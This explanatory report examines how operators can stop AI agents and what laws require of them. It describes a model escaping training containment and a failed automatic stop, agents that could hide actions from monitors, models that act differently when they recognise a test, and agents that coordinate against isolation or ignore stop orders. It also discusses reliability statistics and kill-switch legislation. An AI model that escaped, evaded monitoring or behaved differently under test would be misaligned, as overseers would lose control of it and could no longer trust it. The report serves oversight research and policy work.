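| A staff member acknowledges it | 15 minutes | 60 |
| Staff stop the run by hand | about 162 minutes | 648 |

Such an agent makes 600 of these calls in the 150 minutes after the alert. A perfect detector would have prevented 48 calls, while a working automatic stop would have prevented nearly all the rest. The actual agent seems to have done little harm, but an agent with a payment tool or access to customer records could do a great deal of harm in 600 calls. If 1,200 agents were running, as in the July incident, they would make 720,000 calls.

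Detection was fairly quick by OpenAI's own standards. In the rules it published on 18 August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging concerning activity. The system starts with detectors that use little computing power to inspect the model's internal activity at every token, and passes possible problems to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the work it monitors.

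Under the same rules, the system pages the safety, security and research teams when it finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The run of 20 September continued for about five times that long. It isn't clear from the press accounts whether this alert was in the highest category, or what the staff member did after acknowledging it. The automation may even have delayed the human response, because someone who expects an automatic stop has no obvious reason to stop the run by hand.

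An acknowledgement shows only that a person has seen an alert. Confirming that a run has stopped requires checking the run itself. If OpenAI's system had checked the run a minute after the alert and paged the teams again if it was still active, the delay from the failed stop could have been minutes instead of hours.

In its safety case, the written argument that the training was safe, OpenAI assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The assumption about monitoring was correct. But detecting a violation limits it only if a stop follows, so the safety case also needed evidence that the stop worked.

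### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI ended the affected run and paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company will not resume training that model, even though the training had correctly penalised the behaviour, and plans a new run with more work on alignment. Before restarting, OpenAI wanted to confirm that it had closed the gap and to have testers attack the system again.

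Before resuming training, OpenAI improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, among other fixes, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The statement reproduced in the article describes in some detail how teams of agents tested the containment. It gives no comparable results for the shutdown systems, such as the number of trial stops or how long each took, so outsiders have less evidence that OpenAI fixed those systems than that it fixed the containment.

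There may have been another incident that weekend. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the research firm Transluce found signs that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not replied to questions about this. An operator's record of alerts and response times leaves out whatever its monitoring missed, so it makes detection look better than it is.

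### A stop that comes after the action

Companies that build on OpenAI's models can receive similar protection. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that checks whether an agent is interpreting its user's instructions properly when the agent handles sensitive data or makes destructive changes. The system can stop the conversation if it finds a possible problem.

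The monitor reviews the agent's reasoning and actions asynchronously, while the agent keeps working. This avoids the delay caused by a gate that examines every tool call before it runs. But OpenAI warns that "an action may already have completed before monitoring identifies a concern", and stopping the conversation does not undo that action. If a review takes two minutes and the office assistant makes four tool calls a minute, the assistant can make another eight calls before the stop.

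Automatic stopping is available only if the developer's software sends requests in one of several ways that let OpenAI recognise later messages as part of the same conversation. Other requests through the same interface can produce an alert but no stop, and the monitoring system does not cover an older interface, Chat Completions. Turning on alerts does not turn on automatic stopping. A firm that bought its office assistant from a supplier would probably not know which interface the supplier had chosen.

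Even when OpenAI successfully blocks a request, the developer's software (the harness) must respond correctly to the error OpenAI returns. It must stop sending out further actions and must not retry automatically. Suppose the model has asked for three payments and the harness has made one of them. If the harness doesn't recognise the error, it may make the other two. If it treats every error as a temporary network fault, it might restart the job in a new conversation.

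When the alert's "request_paused" field is true, OpenAI has registered a block, but the agent may still be acting, and its earlier actions may not have been reversed. The developer has to check the state of the task and the tool records. The alert contains only an identifier, which the software must use to retrieve the details, and the reason for the alert may be missing. OpenAI also warns that monitoring can miss problems and flag legitimate work. It advises developers to keep requiring human approval for consequential actions, because approval comes before the action.

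### People as part of the chain

Staff can make a failure worse by trying to repair a system while it is still running, as Knight Capital's staff did on 1 August 2012, when its trading program ran up losses for forty-five minutes. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, Knight had installed new code on only seven of its eight servers. On the eighth, an instruction meant for the new code activated an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight had moved the part of the program that counted how much of an order had been filled, and it had not tested the old function again. The program therefore kept trading after it had completed each order, turning 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades.

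Before the market opened, Knight's staff received 97 automatic emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed these emails as alarms and staff did not usually read them when they arrived. Once trading began, the technology team looked for the cause while the program kept trading. The team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old function there too. Knight had no procedure for serious incidents. A rule to disconnect the program first and investigate afterwards would have limited the loss, even if nobody understood the fault.

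People are also poor at watching for rare events. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied this in the 1940s because radar operators were missing signals late in their shifts. His participants watched a pointer move around a blank clock face for two hours and had to press a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that.

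Automation that usually works can make supervision worse. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, participants operated a simplified flight simulator while an automatic system watched the engine gauges, and they had to catch any faults the system missed. Participants whose system was equally reliable throughout caught about a third of the missed faults, while those whose system alternated between high and low reliability caught about four fifths. People did much better when they only had to watch the gauges, so divided attention was part of the problem. An office manager who supervises an AI assistant among other duties is in a similar position to the participants who did badly.

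Automation also takes away practice, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Operators who rarely run a plant by hand lose the skill to do so, yet they have to take over when conditions are unusual and difficult. Likewise, if an AI assistant processes a firm's invoices for two years, the staff may lack the skill when they have to do it by hand for a week.

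These findings come from instrument displays and factory control rooms. Operators of AI agents more often wait for an alert than watch a screen, which avoids some of the fatigue but makes false alarms matter more. For example, a monitor might review 10,000 sessions a day, one of which contains a violation. If it catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions, it produces about 100 false alarms a day and roughly one real one, so staff who dismiss every alarm will be right about 99% of the time.

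A further check can make the alarms worth acting on. If it passes on 90% of the real alarms and 2% of the false ones, about three in ten of the alarms it passes on are real. Whether this justifies an automatic stop depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. If a needless stop costs the firm 200 euros and a real violation left running costs 10,000, the firm should stop the agent whenever the chance of a real violation is above about 2%. OpenAI's 30-minute rule reflects similar reasoning, since it requires evidence to let the activity continue but not to pause it.

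### How often a neglected stop mechanism fails

Stop mechanisms often fail, and nobody notices until they need to stop the assistant. For example, the password for the settings page may expire, or a software update may disconnect the stop button from the harness. Engineers who design emergency shutdown systems for chemical plants estimate the chance that the mechanism is already broken when someone tries to use it, which they call the average probability of failure on demand.

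Let λ be the average number of such hidden failures per year and T the time between tests, in years. Each test finds any failure, and the operator repairs it at once. When a time t has passed since the last test, the probability that the mechanism is broken is about λt, as long as this number is small. It rises steadily from 0 just after a test to λT just before the next one, so its average is

λT/2

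If an emergency stop breaks once every five years (0.2 failures a year) and is tested yearly, the average chance that it will fail when needed is 0.2 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.1, or one in ten. With monthly tests, the chance is about 0.008. A firm that needs the stop once every two years can expect it to fail about once in 20 years with yearly tests and once in 240 years with monthly tests.

The firm could also have two ways of stopping payments, each sufficient on its own, such as removing the payment tool at the harness and canceling the credential at the bank. If the two fail independently and the firm tests both on the same day each year, the probability that both are broken is about (λt)², which averages (λT)²/3, or 0.013. This is more than 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 because both are most likely to be broken late in the year, when neither has been tested recently. Testing one in January and the other in July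 lowers the average to about 0.008 with no extra tests.

Real channels are seldom independent. The manager may need the same phone to log in to the settings page and to the bank. If a fraction β of failures disables both channels at once, the average is approximately

((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2

When a tenth of failures are shared, the risk is 0.011 + 0.010 = 0.021, and the shared failures account for nearly half of it. Adding a third channel with the same weakness would lower the total only to about 0.011. Giving the manager a separate way to log in to the bank would probably help more.

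| Arrangement, with 0.2 hidden failures a year per channel | Average probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| One channel, tested yearly | 0.1 |
| One channel, tested monthly | 0.008 |
| Two independent channels, both tested yearly | 0.013 |
| Two channels, both tested yearly, a tenth of failures shared | 0.021 |

A test also has to cover the whole chain, from the stop button to the tool it is meant to remove. Suppose the firm clicks the button every month and sees the settings page change, but never checks whether the payment tool has been removed. If this test misses a fifth of the possible failures, those failures stay hidden for years. The average probability of failure on demand over five years is then about 0.107, slightly worse than with a single complete test each year.

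### Faults that are not random

These formulas treat hidden failures as random events that occur at a steady rate, whether or not anyone needs the stop. That assumption is reasonable for worn switches and lost passwords, but it suits software less well, because a programming error causes the same failure whenever the right conditions arise. Knight's error was in place for seven years and had no effect until the firm ran the old code again. No failure rate describes such an error, though one realistic test of the old function could have exposed it.

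The formulas fit even less well when an agent adapts to what it finds. An agent that has discovered a way around its monitor will use it for actions the monitor would flag, which is when the operator needs an alert. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found a weakness in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had since repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the repairs.

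A stop mechanism might work in 999 of 1,000 routine tests and still fail half the time against an agent that is trying to avoid being stopped. Routine tests would not reveal this, because nothing opposes the stop during them. More frequent testing would not help either, because it lowers the average failure probability, λT/2, only for faults that develop between tests, and this failure happens when the agent resists during an emergency.

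Adding a channel may also give less protection than the table suggests. An agent that gained administrator rights on the firm's computer might interfere with both the settings page and the bank login. If one action can defeat both channels, all their failures are shared, and two channels are no better than one. A new version of the model can also change the results, because λ is based on experience with the previous one.

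The arithmetic is still useful for the ordinary parts of the chain, which can fail without interference from an agent. The accounts of the September incident describe no interference by the model with the automatic stop, so the failure may have been a fault that regular tests would have found. To test the stop against an agent that adapts, the operator needs people or other agents to attack it deliberately, as OpenAI had agents do with its sandboxes. Such attacks can uncover particular weaknesses, but a failed attack does not show how often the stop will fail, since the next attacker may be more capable.

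### What a perfect test record is worth

An operator can also estimate reliability by running many trial stops and counting the failures. If there are no failures in n trials, the operator can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n, a rule of thumb called the rule of three. After 300 successful stops, for example, the rate is probably below 1%.

If an override's true failure rate is p, its chance of succeeding n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a 1% failure rate, the chance of passing 300 trials in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and at any higher failure rate it is lower. A single failure in the 300 trials raises the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate from about 1% to about 1.6%.

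Demonstrating high reliability takes many trials. Showing that the failure rate is below 0.1% requires 3,000 successes. The strictest level in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, requires a function that acts on demand to fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Showing this by trials alone would take about 30,000 successes, or about 12 years of testing at ten trials every working day. This is one reason engineers prefer stop mechanisms simple enough to analyse completely.

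The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Sending the same stop order to the same model 300 times in the middle of the same spreadsheet is more like repeating one trial than running 300. The experiments on stop orders found that a model's compliance can vary tenfold between kinds of work. If a tenth of the office assistant's work is of a kind the firm never tested, and the assistant ignores 20% of stop orders there, the overall failure rate is at least 2%. The firm could run 300 trials on the other nine tenths, see no failures, and conclude that the rate was below 1%.

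Language models are also harder to test because they can often recognise a test. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues gave several models 1,000 records of conversations and agent sessions, some from evaluations and some from real use. In random pairs of one evaluation and one real session, Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the evaluation as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing. Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model behaves differently in one, but researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI found that same year that models were less likely to take covert actions when they treated the situation as a test in their written reasoning.

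Even a small amount of such behaviour can make the rule of three unreliable. A model might always stop when it recognises a test but ignore 5% of the orders it believes are real. If it recognises 90% of tests, it will fail only 0.5% of all tests. It would have a 22% chance of passing all 300 trials in a test run, despite a 5% failure rate in real use.

External enforcement is less exposed to this problem because the harness removes the payment tool whether or not the model treats the order as a test. But a model that detects the test may not try other ways to make the payment, so the trial can still overestimate how many payment routes the restriction blocks.

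The firm can avoid artificial tests by stopping real work. If it halts one randomly chosen session every working day, it collects 300 trials in a little over a year. A firm that does this with each of ten such assistants needs about six weeks. The model has no sign that the stop is a test, because the session and its work are real. The firm loses some time, and it has to avoid moments when an abrupt halt would do damage, such as halfway through a batch of payments. It might need a stop at those moments too, so it should rehearse them separately with test accounts.

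### Stand-down drills

Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes that organisations run stand-down drills before giving AI agents access to their systems. In a drill, the organisation tells an agent to stop, then checks that the agent has lost access to systems and has stopped all activity. The article suggests that buyers of AI agents should require these drills, especially in national security and critical infrastructure.

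Operators need to check both that the agent has stopped running and that its credentials no longer work, and they can't rely on the agent's own statement for either. An agent that stops when told to but keeps a working payment credential could start using it again, and somebody else may be able to use it too. An agent that has lost its credentials but is still running may find other resources, or carry on when someone restores its access.

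The drill should also involve agents working as a team. Homeland Security Newswire cites the July incident, in which agents that OpenAI meant to keep separate communicated and then acted together. Tests of one agent at a time could not have revealed this. Even if agents don't cooperate, a complete stop becomes less likely as their number grows. If 20 agents each stop 99% of the time, independently of one another, all 20 stop only about 82% of the time. If 1,200 agents each stop 99.9% of the time, again independently, all of them stop about 30% of the time.

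Cooperation between agents can make the result better or worse than these figures suggest. If one agent assigns work to the rest, stopping it may leave the others waiting for instructions, which looks like a successful stop until another agent starts assigning work. The first agent to receive the stop order might also pass its unfinished task to another agent, trying to be helpful rather than to resist. A drill with the whole team of agents can show whether this happens.

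For the office assistant, the firm could set up a drill with a helper agent, a scheduled email to one of the firm's own addresses and a one-cent payment between two of its own accounts. Halfway through the work, the manager would give the stop order and start timing. She would then look for activity in the mail server's log, the bank's records and the list of running programs, none of which depends on what the agents report. The drill has to continue until the longest-lived credential has expired and the email's scheduled time has passed.

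She should also check again later, because software that keeps services available may restart a stopped program. This is a greater concern for large operators because, as Stan notes, citing Bloomberg, large models run across data centres that companies build to avoid single points of failure, and a company may not control all of them. After a drill halts one copy of an agent, a replacement may still be running on another machine.

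The proposal would give agents no access until the organisation is sure they will stop, which is hard to do literally. A drill can show that an agent loses its access only if the agent has some. Test accounts in a copy of the real environment could provide it, but they make it easier for a model to recognise the drill. Even many successful drills cannot make an organisation completely sure that its agents will stop. The organisation could start with a few harmless permissions, repeat the drill on live work and add more dangerous tools only as successful drills accumulate. It would also have to repeat the drill after each change to the model, the harness or the composition of the team, since earlier successes came from a different system.

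## What do laws and standards require operators to be able to stop?

Few laws require an operator to run drills like these, or even to be able to stop an AI system. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. None fully sets out how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve afterwards or when the system may run again. Technical standards such as ISO/IEC TS 8200 describe control points in more detail, but they bind an operator only if a law or contract adopts them.

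### The stop function in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems. The provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Those people must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, and to intervene in its operation or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. A button that stopped a batch of payments halfway, with no record of which suppliers had been paid, would probably not meet that requirement. Perez notes that such rules seldom specify what counts as a safe state, how to handle a system that resists, or who is accountable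 if nobody acts in time.

Article 14 only loosely covers restricting a system without stopping it entirely. An overseer who can intervene in a system's operation might be able to remove a single tool, but a provider could probably also comply with a button that stops everything. Providers have to test high-risk systems before selling them, and for many systems they assess their own compliance. The Act doesn't set a schedule for testing the stop function after that.

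Many AI agents will fall outside these rules. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. The high-risk category covers certain regulated products and their safety components, along with eight listed areas of use, such as education and the administration of justice. An office assistant that pays invoices would probably not be high-risk. If the firm also used it to shortlist job applicants, Article 14 would normally apply once the high-risk duties take effect. The EU has postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

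Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's approach to oversight, even for high-risk agents, poorly suited to systems meant to work largely without people. They also argue that the Act assumes a system has clear bounds when it goes into use and fairly stable risks afterward. An agent that gains a new tool every month doesn't fit these assumptions.

The Act also lets the European Commission require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall general-purpose models, such as those on which agents run. This power determines whether a model stays on the market, and it would be a slow way to stop an agent that is already doing damage.

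### Limits of time and area for autonomous weapons

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023, deals much more directly with restricting where and how a system acts. It covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention, and weapons that attack only targets a person has chosen. Designers must allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when these weapons use force. A person doesn't have to approve every shot, because a commander can also exercise judgment by deciding when, where and why to use the weapon.

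Tests must show that a weapon completes its attacks within a timeframe and geographic area that match what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get further input from an operator before continuing. Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to search a valley for thirty minutes. If it has found no target when the time is up, or if the target has driven into the next valley, the drone may not continue the attack without further input from an operator. These limits on area and time still work if the enemy jams the radio link, provided the drone can still determine its location and the time.

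The directive also requires that the department be able to disengage or deactivate deployed AI that behaves in unintended ways. The controls must give trained operators clear procedures for switching functions off. Because a weapon that has lost contact can't receive a command to stop, weapons that attack only targets chosen by a person must be designed not to pick new targets when communications fail.

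Its testing rules are stricter than Article 14's. The department must test these weapons in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt, and test them again if a change, such as one made through machine learning, alters how they operate. Senior officials review certain weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews when there is an urgent military need.

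The directive is department policy, so the department can change it without a vote in Congress. It also excludes cyberspace capabilities, so its limits on time and area would not cover a military AI agent that broke into computer networks, even though such an agent could cross a boundary much faster than a drone.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

No American statute gives officials a general power to stop a civilian AI system. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's first statement on the Hugging Face attack, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to create such a power.

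The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others through a hosted service or similar channel and earn at least $500 million a year from it. The secretary of homeland security would update these definitions every year. A company that only published a model's weights might not be covered, and it could not stop other people's copies.

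A covered company would have to be able to do four things:

- stop the system from producing output
- end users' access to it
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use
- shut the system down

The office assistant's provider could meet all four requirements and still be unable to cancel the payments waiting at the bank. The bill covers access to the model and leaves control of the agent's other resources with whoever already has it.

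The bill requires less narrowing than its announcement suggests. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a duty to maintain the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down a system. The bill's text only requires the secretary to consider mandating graduated measures, which include slowing a system down, restricting one of its capabilities or moving users to an earlier version. The only narrowing it guarantees is the suspension of individual accounts.

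The secretary could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. Such incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown order, a system hiding its actions from a monitor, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. They also include loss of control, where a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. If an agent sabotaged its own shutdown, that would count as a covered incident even if the agent did no other harm.

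The definition excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". This is awkward because the sponsors cite the Hugging Face attack as a reason for the bill, and that attack began during a test. The exclusion arguably ends when agents leave the controlled environment, but the bill doesn't make this clear.

A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then verify this by audit or inspection. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, so a company with the minimum revenue could owe a full year's revenue in fines after 25 days.

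These checks come only after an order. The bill requires no routine test of the shutdown mechanism, and the secretary's standards for shutting systems down would be voluntary. A technical defect would not count as a violation if the company fixed it within 30 days of discovering it. This grace period is reasonable if a company tests the mechanism often, but one that never does may never discover the defect, in which case the 30 days would never start.

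An official order would also be too slow for many incidents. Before issuing one, the secretary would have to establish what happened and consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. Companies would have up to 15 days to report an incident. OpenAI's staff took about two and a half hours to stop the September training run by hand, and even that was far too long. In such emergencies, the bill would help mainly by making companies build a stop they can use themselves.

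By late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, the incoming chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants Congress to pass it before the newly elected members take their seats. Otherwise it lapses in early January and a member will have to reintroduce it.

### A switch that companies control

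Republican Senator John Kennedy has proposed the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States, but the companies would decide when to use it. His public description mentions only shutting a system down, not restricting it or testing the switch.

Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy asked the Senate on 16 September to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Rand Paul, also a Republican, blocked the request. He asked whether doctors would have to build kill switches into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first. Kennedy replied that another study would only cause delay. The bill is still pending, but it too lapses in January.

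The next Congress may be more receptive. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists mandatory kill switches among the ideas with support in both parties. But the law firm considers the scope and timing of any legislation uncertain because Democrats will control Congress while Donald Trump remains president. Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The accord he signed with six technology companies in September relies mainly on voluntary measures, such as internal and external safety audits.

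### California's order and the recommendations that followed

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order on AI safety on 18 September. Two years earlier, he had vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to maintain a full shutdown capability. The new order doesn't require a kill switch, as CBS News reported in *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. The order gave officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to state law.

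Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reports that the order required their recommendations to advance a kill switch whose effectiveness an independent organisation would verify on an ongoing basis. None of the bills in Congress would require this.

The resulting report would let the state order a shutdown. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials could do so on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of a model. The state could therefore act before any harm occurred, whereas the federal bill requires an incident first. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, which favours restricting a model over shutting it down when a restriction is enough. They would also have to lift the order once the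 danger had passed, and investigate afterwards.

CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes the power as a backstop for when a company refuses to contain its own system. Developers of large systems would also have to show that they can shut their models down, and report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. None of this is law. Legislators could propose bills from 7 December, and any that pass next year will go to Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra.

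The table sets the rules and proposals side by side.

| Instrument | Who holds the override | What it must be able to do | Required testing | Narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | people assigned by the organisation using the system | interrupt the system and leave it in a safe state | before sale | loosely, through a power to intervene |
| Directive 3000.09 | commanders and operators | break off an attack; deactivate the weapon | realistic tests, repeated after relevant changes | yes, by time and area |
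| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | the company, under federal orders if necessary | stop output, end access, shut down | none before an order; an audit after it | by account; other measures optional |
| AI Emergency Button Act (bill) | the company | shut down | none in Kennedy's description | none in Kennedy's description |
| California recommendations | the company, under state orders if necessary | shut down in an emergency | demonstrations by the developer | yes, if it removes the threat |

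### More than one place to stop an agent

Most of these instruments treat the system as something one organisation can switch off. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, is broader. Its companion report on agents lists ten principles for managing their risks. One is interruptibility, the ability to halt an agent while it is working. Two others are least privilege, which gives an agent only the access its task requires and so leaves the operator less to stop, and human oversight, which puts someone in a position to stop it.

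The companion report divides responsibility among developers, the organisations that use agents, cloud platforms and open-source projects, on the grounds that none of them can ensure an agent's safety alone. It acknowledges that the evidence for its principles is uneven and that groups of agents are among the less settled areas. The report is a scientific consensus and is not binding.

Perez makes a legal argument for a similar view, contrasting an AI agent with an escalator, which has an obvious hazard and a stop button beside it that anyone can press. Several organisations share control of an agent, stopping it at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere, and a capable system may work around the attempt to stop it. A legal requirement to install a switch doesn't establish who may use it, what evidence they need, or who is responsible for a mistake.

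Perez therefore proposes two forms of external enforcement. One is a duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at every site where someone can halt it. For the office assistant, that might mean the firm's harness, the provider's model service and the rented computer. The other is a power for authorities to order a stop at the infrastructure layer, meaning the computing services the agent depends on. Regulators and independent evaluators would have a right to the evidence they need to decide on a stop. Because some stops will fail, he also wants backup arrangements that don't rely on AI.

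In one study, language models from two laboratories independently classified some 1,400 reported incidents to find out how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents retained, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and social harms, and mostly the technical means for physical harms and for agents.

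If that is right, giving officials the power to order a stop will do little about agents unless someone also has to build a way to stop them. However, the figures depend on how the two models interpreted the reports, and incidents that someone stopped early may never have been reported.

### Objections to a mandated switch

Critics of the bills point out that large models run in many data centres, some of which the developer may not control. This is less of an obstacle when the developer offers the model only as a service. For example, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from every customer in June, and Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down. The objection is stronger for agents whose parts belong to different companies, a problem that Perez's duty at each site addresses. It is strongest for published weights, which the developer cannot recall even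 if the law requires it.

A shutdown can also harm people who depend on the system. IT Brew suggests that stopping a model could disrupt critical services. The Kill Switch Act would require the secretary to consider that risk when writing the rules, and to consider requiring companies to be able to move users to a backup. The Act's thresholds also partly address Paul's question, since a doctor's practice would earn far less than $500 million from an AI system. But if the prescription software ran on a covered model, an order to the model's developer would still cut it off. A backup must be built beforehand to help, and an operator who can disable one dangerous capability may not need it.

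Whoever holds a central switch may misuse it. Critics can point to the government's June directive to Anthropic, in which the Commerce Department used export controls without disclosing a specific national-security finding. Anthropic disputed the need for the directive but accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It restored full access on 1 July, after training a filter against the weakness the government had cited.

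Supporters can answer that a statute would constrain a power that officials already improvise. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company could ask the secretary within 48 hours to reconsider an order, and could also challenge it in a federal appeals court. The secretary would have to report each order to Congress. But the request would not suspend the order, and the secretary would have five days to respond, so a mistaken shutdown could last a week before the company had an answer. The California plan would let a developer ask a court to suspend an order temporarily.

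Kennedy's bill avoids government misuse by leaving the decision with companies. But a company may hesitate to stop its main product because it would lose revenue. Under either arrangement, an intruder could take over the controls and misuse them. Keeping the controls inside the company, with officials sending orders that its staff can verify, at least avoids having one government switch that controls every system.

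The worry about false confidence is harder to answer. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, supports the Kill Switch Act, arguing that "brakes are the reason cars go fast". He expects developers who can shut down their agents to release them faster and in higher-stakes markets. That is an advantage if the shutdown controls work, but if they don't, the law will have encouraged companies to put agents where a failure does more damage.

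IT Brew asks what would prevent an agent that can escape its limits from also disabling the switch. One answer is to put the control beyond the agent's reach, and the article mentions hardware-level products such as Nvidia's Sentry, which is meant to monitor and quarantine agents that leave their boundaries. People can also fail to use a switch that works. Perez describes a man who was caught in an escalator at a Massachusetts station in February 2026 and died ten days later. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and nobody pressed the marked stop button.

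Regular independent tests would reduce the false confidence if the testers are free to report failures. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI labs so that the labs will keep working with them. The California panel suggests that the state consider assigning auditors instead of letting companies choose them, and that it revoke the licences of auditors that lose their independence.
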